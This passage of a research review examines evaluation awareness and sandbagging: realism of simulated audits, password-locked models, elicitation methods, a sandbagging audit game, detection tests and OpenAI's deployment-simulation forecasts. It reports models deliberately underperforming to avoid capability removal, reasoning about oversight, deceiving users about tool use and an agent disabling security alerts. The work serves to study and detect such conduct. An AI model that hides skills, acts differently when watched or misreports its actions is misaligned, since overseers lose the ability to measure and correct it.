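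Metagaming is also difficult to track. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of this training stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct nearly disappeared. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

### Making a simulation more convincing

Testers who can't rule out that a model recognises a test can try to make recognition harder. The most detailed attempt so far is *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses Petri, an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer system for the model under test. Petri is designed to detect misconduct, so the results concern conduct rather than capability, but they also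 show how hard it is to build a convincing environment.

The first technique uses extra computing time on every move the auditor makes. The auditor drafts four possible messages or tool results. In each of two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticises each draft for anything that looks staged, and the auditor revises it. Copies of the model under test then compare the drafts in pairs until one remains, which the auditor uses.

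To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model a simulated transcript alongside a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the simulated one half the time.

| Tested model | Ordinary simulation wins | Refined simulation wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
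| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four improved but still identified the real transcript at least 74% of the time. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because copies of the same model chose the drafts and judged the result. Unprompted remarks about testing also became rarer, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from choosing drafts the judge would favour.

The second technique put the tested model inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools matched those in actual use. In 24 coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for three other models were too small to distinguish from chance, and the models mentioned testing about as often as before. Combining the harness with refined messages worked best for every model.

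The unusual scenarios don't fully explain the low figures. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started simulations from the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each one with the original session. With either technique alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In a similar comparison, Souly and colleagues had found that their older models performed close to chance. The studies used different transcripts and simulators, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure progress, but a simulation that passed with older models may not pass with newer ones.

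Models can also differ in whether the same environment convinces them. In an earlier version of the experiment, the ordinary simulation won 66% of comparisons when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. If these models changed their effort when they recognised a test, this difference could produce a model-by-context interaction. The experiment didn't examine whether they do change their effort.

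Making the audits more realistic also changed what they tested. With refined messages, the auditor followed its original instructions less closely, especially when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism. GPT-5.5's misconduct fell, apparently because the refined scenarios left out situations that had provoked drastic action, such as documented wrongdoing with nobody to report it to. Sonnet 4.6's misconduct rose because it often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. Lower awareness alone therefore can't explain these shifts. A capability test could have the same problem if making it more realistic also made the task easier or harder, as happened when Cao and colleagues turned mathematics problems into stories.

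### Why more detail can backfire

A rich environment may be less convincing than a sparse one, because every added detail has to agree with the rest. An email might refer to a meeting that isn't in anyone's calendar, or a file might mention a colleague who joined the company a year later. An agent with 775 files has many more chances to notice such mistakes than an agent with nine.

One mistake in a simulation can outweigh many carefully made details. Suppose nine details are each 1.2 times as common in real workplaces as in simulations. If they are independent, together they lower the odds of a test by a factor of 1.2⁹, or about 5.2. A single contradiction that is 20 times as common in simulations raises the odds by a factor of 20, so they end up almost four times as high as they started. The same logic applies to models even if they don't do this arithmetic.

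Real companies also have contradictory files, so a contradiction suggests a test only if it is a kind that real companies seldom produce. Two versions of a budget look normal. A tool that happens to do exactly what the scenario needs looks contrived, and Souly and colleagues list such "suspiciously convenient" tools among the faults of the original Petri, along with obviously fake results and users who don't behave like people. Hua and Lian used a real firm's records for PharmaCo, which should have preserved many ordinary inconsistencies, although rewriting the records could have added others.

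The experimental evidence on conflicting details is indirect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the system prompt told models that they were talking to real users, but the style of the prompts suggested a test. The models still judged that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time. Those rates were the lowest of any system prompt, so the statement reduced suspicion but did not remove it. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that giving the auditor about eight times as many turns, spread over several attempts, did little to improve realism with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even in the most realistic attempt. Those transcripts were three to five times as long, which may have given the models more material in which to find flaws. A direct test would plant contradictions in one copy of a simulated company, leave another copy consistent, and compare how often models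 recognised each as a test.

Testers can avoid inventing much of a test by starting from real material. Ahlqvist and colleagues mention an OpenAI method in which a new model continues real conversations. Models suspect a test about as rarely under this method as in ordinary use.

### Whether recognition changes capability scores

The cleanest way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's performance would be to give it the same problems twice and change only a label that identifies them as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses nearly this design. Every prompt begins with the same sentence about being a helpful assistant. One version adds nothing, another adds that the company logs responses to improve its service, and a third adds that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation. Comparing the versions separates the effect of being tested from that of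 being monitored. The study measured how often models refused requests, which is conduct rather than ability, but the same labels could easily be added to coding problems.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, answered correctly when given the same tasks in exam-style and everyday wording. They tested it at medium and high reasoning effort. The table shows the change in success rate from everyday to exam wording.

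| Task | Runs per condition | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and dates | 50 | +2 points | +12 points |
| Repairing code | 19 | 0 | +5 |
| Arithmetic, told that someone will review the reasoning | 24 | −4 | +8 |
| Arithmetic, exam instructions in Urdu | 24 | +8 | −13 |

The changes go in both directions, and most amount to one, two or three answers. Even the 12-point gain could be chance, because the standard error of that difference would be nearly 9 points if the model got about three-quarters of the answers right and the runs were independent.

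The two versions of the prompt also differed in more than their apparent purpose. The exam version asked the model to show its steps, while the everyday version asked for only the answer. Showing steps can help with arithmetic whether or not the prompt looks like an exam. It also made the model about 40 percentage points less likely to reply with just a number, so a strict grader could have recorded a drop in accuracy even where the model's answers were right. In another task, on citing sources, the exam version required exactly three references while the everyday version let the model admit that it had none, so the two success rates measure different things.

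Researchers can also alter the model's internal representation of being tested without changing the prompt. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the weights of three open models to strengthen or weaken this signal. In QwQ-32B, the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned a test was 17.7% before the edit, 57.9% after strengthening and 0.8% after weakening. The edits also changed how often models carried out harmful requests, but the direction of the change varied by model. For Qwen3-32B, weakening the signal doubled the rate on realistic requests.

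This is good evidence that recognition can affect conduct, but it doesn't show that recognition makes a model better or worse at mathematics. Applying the method to capability would also require a control for damage to the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions of a similar kind sometimes left Qwen3-32B giving empty answers, so a falling score might mean that the intervention had damaged the model. Testers would have to make an equally large change in an unrelated direction and check that the score didn't fall.

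There is therefore little direct evidence that merely recognising a test changes capability scores. Most of it comes from one small model tested on a few dozen problems, with wording that changed the instructions as well as the label. The results are also too imprecise to rule out a change of several points.

### Giving a model a reason to do badly

Models can underperform when the setting gives them a reason to. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave three models a folder containing a set of problems and a document about the test. One version of the document said that low scores would lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities. A second, plainly worded version said the same about high scores. Another model produced the third version by repeatedly rewriting the second to make it more persuasive.

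The plain warning about high scores had almost no effect, lowering accuracy by at most 4.4 points across the three models and four sets of problems. The persuasive version had a large effect in most cases. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 97.8% to 4.0%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 99.8% to 26.5%. But Haiku lost less than a point on programming problems.

All three documents stated that the model was being tested, and the models opened the document in every trial, so their knowledge of the test was much the same throughout. The large drops came from the consequences the document described and how forcefully it was worded. The experiment shows that context can make a score drastically understate capability, but not that a model will underperform when it works out for itself that it is being tested. The models are also well behind current ones, and an ordinary benchmark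 contains no such document.

Chaudhary argues that the models were reasoning strategically rather than just following a hint in the text. When he replaced their reasoning with the reasoning they had written under the first document, they gave the right answer in 99.3% of 2,419 cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because the replacement text already contained the steps to the right answer and would probably have corrected an error with almost any cause. The paper's claim that models also underperformed without showing it in their reasoning is based on about three of those cases.

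On a set of harder science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o-mini often planned to give a wrong answer and then gave the right one. In one case it wrote that it would choose $25,300 to protect itself, then submitted the correct answer, $23,000. This was rare in simple arithmetic, where the model only had to pick any option other than the correct one.

OpenAI found a smaller effect in a more recent model without optimising the text. In one of its test environments, o3 learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. OpenAI judged that the model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs at the end of the training stage described above, and that the released model did so in 10.8%. OpenAI also ran a version in which a score below the threshold would block deployment. Over that training stage, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the version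 that gave the model a reason to do badly. A tester who wants to know whether recognition matters should therefore vary the apparent consequences of a high score as well as the realism of the setting.

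## Models built to hide a skill

OpenAI had to judge which of o3's poor answers were deliberate, because nobody knew exactly what o3 could have scored. The same problem affects any low score on an ordinary test. If a tester rewrites the prompt and the score stays low, either the model lacks the skill or the new prompt also failed to bring it out.

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a model that has a skill and training it to show the skill only when a password appears in the prompt. The password gives no help with the task. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly with the password and 30% without it, its capability is at least 90%, and the training has given it a propensity to withhold part of that. A tester who doesn't have the password then tries to restore the score, and someone who does can grade the attempt:

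recovery = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

An attempt that raises the score from 30% to 75% has recovered 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%.

The design works only if the model still has the skill after the training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) checks this by looking for the correct solution in the reasoning a model writes before it gives a worse answer. Without such a check, testers could be trying to recover a skill the model has lost.

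### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compares elicitation methods on locked models. Some of the models had only a password lock, while others also had circuit-breaking, which reroutes the model's internal activity and makes the skill harder to recover. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

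Activation steering usually adds a fixed push to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Le and colleagues suspected that the push was landing in the wrong place. Their own method sets the activation to the position it has when the model answers honestly:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is a unit vector that separates honest answers from withheld ones, and *t*\* is the usual position of honest answers along *v*. The formula replaces the activation's current position along *v* with *t*\*.

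In one small model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved the position from the locked value to the unlocked value, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply about 61% of the way, at roughly +31. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, which explains why that simpler edit recovered 26% of the missing score.

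| Locked model | Recovery on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|
| Eleven models made by Le and colleagues | 94% to 101% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from *The Elicitation Game* | 99% |
| Mistral-7B base version, from *The Elicitation Game* | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B, from *The Elicitation Game* | 44% |

Fine-tuning did about equally well on the eleven models. The new method also recovered code generation in three specialised coding models, but Le and colleagues had locked those models themselves and did not try the method on the original study's coding models. The new method failed on circuit-broken models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the original failure of steering as a result about circuit-broken models, so the two studies may disagree less than Le and colleagues suggest.

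The method needs examples of the model answering honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and withheld answers are enough, but an auditor who only suspects that a model is hiding something may have none. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) adds that such edits require access to the model's weights, and a tester with that access can already use fine-tuning.

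Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also compared honest and withheld answers in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They measured which attention heads, the components that carry information between words, tended to vary together. In four models, heads in the same group were less connected when the model was underperforming. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the skill than switching off random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

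The drop in connectivity ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed connectivity by up to 0.24 points. If a model's history is unknown, a small shift could therefore come from either the model hiding a skill or an ordinary rewording of the prompt.

### An audit with harmless models mixed in

Attempts to recover a hidden skill are easier to grade than claims that a model is hiding one, because such claims can be false. Taylor and colleagues tested both in a contest between a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and the blue team had to work out which two. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

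To win, the blue team had to put the probability of hiding at 90% or more for both models that hid a skill and at 50% or less for the three harmless ones. It also had to support each accusation with clear evidence.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid skills on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid skills on security tasks | 93% | 49% |
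| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It accused all three harmless models of hiding skills at first, and two of them at the end. The estimates are probably somewhat exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confidence. Oak's correct classification in the first phase rested partly on a mistake, because the blue team was most confident that Oak was hiding skills on a set of reasoning tasks where it wasn't.

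The most telling false alarm was Yew, a copy of the small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook ordinary weaknesses, such as repeating a command that had already failed, for signs of deceit.

The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, and its transcripts showed nothing suspicious. Prompting was no more reliable than reading transcripts. One prompt raised Oak's score on the security tasks by 8 points, but harmless models often gained as much or more, sometimes from text unrelated to the task. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

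The blue team's probes, trained to detect dishonesty in a model's activations, picked out Cedar on many tasks. They also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results. After the contest, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the two models built to hide skills. The best score across noise levels was on average 9.4% above the normal score on tasks where the models were hiding skills and 3.8% above it on tasks where they weren't. Some of either gain could be luck in picking the best score, so a difference this small is hard to use for detecting hidden skills.

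Training on a single correct example of a task worked best. It fully restored Cedar's performance and would have restored Oak's, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the security tasks. Harmless models improved too, and Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Some of these gains may be inflated, because the blue team trained each model many times on the example and kept whichever stage scored highest on the test.

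Training Cedar on a science question also raised its score on the security tasks by 17 points. Oak hid only one skill, and training it on examples from other tasks did not recover that skill. Training the models to stop refusing requests helped neither of them.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is more practical than detecting it. A tester who only wants the model's best score doesn't need to know whether training overcame deliberate hiding or an ordinary failure to elicit the skill.

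### Scoring worse than a guess

A test from clinical psychology could help detect hiding from the answers alone. A person with severe memory loss who is asked which of two pictures they have seen before should guess correctly about half the time. Someone who is right far less often must recognise many of the correct pictures to avoid them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this reasoning to three small language models. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question. A model that guesses at random should get about 50 right (500 × 0.1), with a standard deviation of about 6.7 (√(500 × 0.1 × 0.9)). Three models and four subjects gave 12 tests, so Cacioli divided the usual 1% threshold by 12, to about 0.083%, to limit false alarms. A random guesser has about a 0.10% chance of getting 30 or fewer right, which is just above the threshold, and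 about a 0.055% chance of getting 29 or fewer. A model therefore has to score 5.8% (29 out of 500) or lower to count as significantly below chance.

This is a demanding standard. Suppose a model knows 200 of the 500 answers, deliberately gets those questions wrong and guesses on the rest. It will get about 30 right on average, so the test will miss it slightly more than half the time. A model that aims for a believable 20% will never fail the test.

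When a prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, none of the 12 scores was significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction, so their results are weak evidence about the test. Llama-3-8B did score lower, mainly because it favoured certain letters. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 points when it was told to underperform.

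The models that ignored this instruction could still avoid right answers. When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%. The below-chance test can therefore work, but only on a model that underperforms by avoiding answers it knows.

Cacioli then tested whether Llama preferred certain letters or the answers beside them. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), he rotated the options, and Llama still chose E about half the time. The result was less clear on individual questions, where Llama kept the same letter in only 37.3% of cases, below the 50% threshold he had set in advance for confirmation.

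A lopsided spread of answer letters may be a sign that a model is hiding a skill, but it can also come from confusion. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two Llama models on six versions of the instruction. The most complicated version asked them to work out the right answer and then avoid it. Given that version, Llama-3-8B chose option I 99.9% of the time, the same letter it chose when it saw no question. It had probably failed to carry out the instruction, and confusion over an unfamiliar test format would produce much the same score.

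### Incompetence or strategy

The order of a model's scores may also reveal that it is hiding a skill. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that wants to do dangerous things and takes a series of 50 tests. Each test adds to a danger score. If the total reaches a threshold, the developers shut the agent down. Otherwise, they release it to act freely for a further period. The agent's best strategy is to hold back enough to stay under the threshold.

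Dyer and colleagues compare how likely a sequence of scores is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability if incompetent / probability if strategic

A low ratio suggests a strategic agent. In the simulation, the incompetent agent always takes its weakest action, which earns the top score of 90 1% of the time. The strategic agent's strongest action earns it 75% of the time. When the threshold is generous, the strategic agent starts with its strongest action and holds back later. It is then 75², or 5,625, times as likely as the incompetent agent to open with two scores of 90.

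When the threshold is strict and release is valuable, the strategic agent plays safe almost from the start. The two agents then behave alike, which makes the test nearly useless. Dyer and colleagues suggest that testers could make hiding easier to detect by not letting agents learn how strict the threshold is or how long they would be free after release.

The method also assumes that the agent knows the threshold, plans perfectly and doesn't try to fool this particular test. The tester has to know in advance what incompetence looks like, and Dyer and colleagues have only tried the method in simulation. In a rich environment, an honest agent could start a long job well and then lose track as its memory fills up. Because the method compares only two explanations, strategy and incompetence, the resulting drop in scores would look strategic.

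### From built-in hiding to ordinary failure

A password-locked model has something like a switch, which helps explain why a few examples can unlock it. An ordinary model that does worse in a crowded workplace may have no such switch. In PharmaCo, agents lost marks mainly because they hadn't read the evidence, and editing a model's activations as it answers can't give it the contents of a document it never opened.

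Methods for unlocking hidden skills don't carry over reliably from one kind of hiding to another. Le and colleagues found that a direction fitted on school science questions could unlock hazardous knowledge in models with the same kind of lock. But the directions for hiding caused by a prompt and hiding caused by fine-tuning were almost unrelated, and neither direction worked on the other kind of hiding. A tool that works on locked models may therefore miss a problem with a different cause.

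Le and colleagues also trained a small model by trial and error to fail whenever its prompt suggested a test, without using a fixed password. This is closer to the worry about evaluation awareness. Their method recovered 99% of the missing score, but the researchers had rewarded the model for failing in a particular context. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decides for itself to underperform might resist retraining, or might be easier to catch because it has to reason about its plan.

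Gains from fine-tuning are harder to interpret in an ordinary model, because there is no password to show how much skill the model already had. Oak's password raised its score on the security tasks by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. Hiding can account for only 13 of those points, so the other roughly 22 must come from new learning or ordinary under-elicitation. Without the password, a tester might have attributed all 35 to hiding.

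Failed attempts to draw out a hidden skill are a better guide to ordinary models than successful attempts are. Cedar had skills that a long series of prompts didn't bring out, so an ordinary model that doesn't improve with better prompts may also have more skill than it shows. Because harmless models improved with prompting and training, a large gain is weak evidence that a model was holding back on purpose.

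Training on examples may also be impractical for the work that rich environments are built to test. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and warn that for open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to produce an exemplary answer to train on. Trial-and-error training needs only a reliable way to judge the results, but a model could defeat it by never performing well enough to be rewarded.

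## Comparisons between tests and real use

Most of the experiments so far compared one test with another. A test score matters mainly for what it predicts about ordinary use, so some researchers measure a model in a test and then look for the same behaviour in real conversations or work.

Real use contains combinations that few test builders would think of. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the company's security alerts. The mistake could happen only with both an ordinary instruction and a working alert system, and a sparse test would probably have contained only one of them.

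This design gives researchers less control over what changes between the two settings. Real users choose their own tasks, react to the model's replies and rarely grade the result, so the task, the people and the scoring all change along with the surroundings. Context may explain part of a gap between test results and real use, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much.

A model's conduct is easier to compare between tests and real use than its capability. A developer can search a million conversations for a particular kind of misconduct, but judging whether each conversation produced good work would require an expert who knew what the user needed.

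### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is designed to keep the tasks and users the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how the method forecasts the behavior of a model that is about to replace an older one.

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, the team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model and keeps each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next reply in place of the old one. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. For each known kind, another language model grades the replies under fixed instructions, and the team uses the resulting rate as its forecast. After the release, the team checks the forecast by applying the same grader to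 real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Their forecasts therefore apply to real use in sparser settings.

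In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. For example, if the real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 would be off by that factor. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had looked something up. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

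The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but those forecasts used a method that had been changed after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

### What the forecasts beat, and what they didn't

A developer may care more about whether misbehaviour will rise or fall than about its exact rate. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 comparable cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%), which is close to chance.

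There are only thirteen cases, and the two methods can have differed in correctness on only five or seven of them. If neither method were better and the cases were independent, a split this lopsided would happen by chance between 6% and 13% of the time. When Williams and colleagues included the kinds of misbehaviour that the Challenging Prompts don't cover, the simulation was right about the direction 84% of the time.

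A simpler forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no more accurate on average. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that it would be, and they report that this prediction failed. The table shows how often the simulation had the smaller error.

| Change in the real rate | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
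|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| By less than 1.5 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

OpenAI emphasises the top row because large changes matter most to a decision about release. But the way the table divides the cases partly determines which forecast does better in each row. A forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every top-row case and by less than that in every bottom-row case. Nobody knows before a release which row a given misbehaviour will fall into, so a developer who relies on the simulation gets a warning of some large changes but accepts extra error where little has changed.

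The automated audit has less evidence behind it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in these ChatGPT conversations, so the evidence for the audit comes from one fairly common behaviour.

The method cannot reliably measure rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000 and still uses adversarial tests to look for rarer failures.

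### Why simulated conduct differed from real conduct

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation treats the model differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 twice, first with conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2 and then with conversations they had begun with GPT-5.4 itself:

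forecast / real rate = (rate with old conversations / rate with new conversations) × (rate with new conversations / real rate)

The ratio of the two simulated rates measures the effect of the change in conversations. The remaining ratio compares simulated GPT-5.4 with real GPT-5.4 on the same sort of conversations, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast may be accurate even when the simulation is poor.

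The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that they ran the model through different software than ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so the context changed the model's behavior. The effect was large, even though no user would have seen the difference in software.

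Real use also changes from week to week. The typical variation in a misbehaviour's rate while one model was in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from updates to the system prompt, which changed the model's instructions. A test result that matches real use in one month may therefore not match it in another.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for choosing between two products.

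### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Deployment Simulation generates only the last turn of a conversation, so there should be few signs of a test. To check, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify GPT-5.2's conversations as real use or tests. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming (any reasoning about grading or oversight).

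| Material | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

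Real and simulated conversations match closely partly because they are identical up to the final reply. The match still shows that replacing the reply added no obvious clue that a conversation was simulated. Most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The three capability tests at the bottom are more relevant to test scores. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of them when asked, but it reasoned about grading in only 1.46% of its AIME answers, compared with 29.06% on SWE-bench. The two tests are equally recognisable, so recognition can't explain the difference. A coding agent may have more reason to think about hidden checks than a model solving an equation. Williams and colleagues did not report whether this reasoning changed the scores.

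These rates may not hold for newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic thinks that models may recognise tests more often than its own measurements suggest (reported by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

### Simulating the tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which can depend on files or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would not restore their earlier state, and the model might cause the damage that the test was meant to predict.

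Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff. The simulator could see the original session, so it could repeat the recorded result when the new agent made the same call. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood on the day of that session, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and read from network services without changing them.

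Williams and colleagues tested the result by showing a GPT-5.4 judge the real ending of a session and a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ahlqvist and colleagues' simulations, which also started from real coding sessions, were mistaken for the real session in fewer than 20% of such comparisons with either of their techniques alone. Access to the actual code may explain much of the difference, but the two studies also used different judges. Williams and colleagues adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against their own judge, so the simulator may fool that judge more often than it would fool others.

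Misconduct rates are a second way to check tests against real use. When GPT-5.4 worked with simulated tools, most of its misconduct rates were close to those in real sessions. OpenAI describes the agreement as only just within the margin of error.

A simulated environment can give a realistic response that is wrong. For example, a simulated shop might confirm that an agent has cancelled an order but leave the order active in its records. A grader who checks the records will then fail the agent, even though it did its job.

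*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make this sort of mistake. It used 400 tool calls from 167 simulated systems, such as one that manages a mutual fund. For each call, the model received the system's full state and the tool's code, and had to give the tool's reply and every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the real code.

All seven models almost always left the state alone when the call changed nothing. They did much worse when something had to change. DeepSeek-V3.2's results were typical of this pattern:

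| Changes to the state | Correct reply | Correct state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

In the middle group, the reply was right in 76.5% of cases, but the state was right in only 8.5%. In at least 68% of cases, then, the agent would have received a correct reply from a system whose state was wrong. The agent could not notice the error until a later step depended on that state.

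A predicted state counted as correct only if it matched exactly, and some of the correct states may have depended on details such as the current time, which the model could not always know. The models also ran without their reasoning modes. Even so, when a benchmark uses a language model to simulate a whole workplace, the simulator's mistakes could easily lower an agent's score. OpenAI's simulator avoids some of these mistakes because it can run the code instead of predicting what the code would do.

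### When models did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models behaved worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what testers usually worry about. They studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do, then looked for comparable decisions in records of real use.

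All six models did worse in the test than in real use. Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and says the real decisions came from anonymised Codex sessions. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The agents' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Agents respected the warning in 46.1% of all test runs. They did so in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. This makes sense, because an agent trying to pass a prompt injection test is supposed to ignore unexpected instructions, and it can mistake a warning in a file for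 one.

Those figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the failure, because a better model might both guess correctly and respect more warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agents. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose and telling them a wrong one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

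Only this experiment in the study isolates context, because only the stated purpose changed. However, telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. The result shows that a test's apparent purpose can change an agent's behavior, but an agent that guesses the purpose itself may react less strongly.

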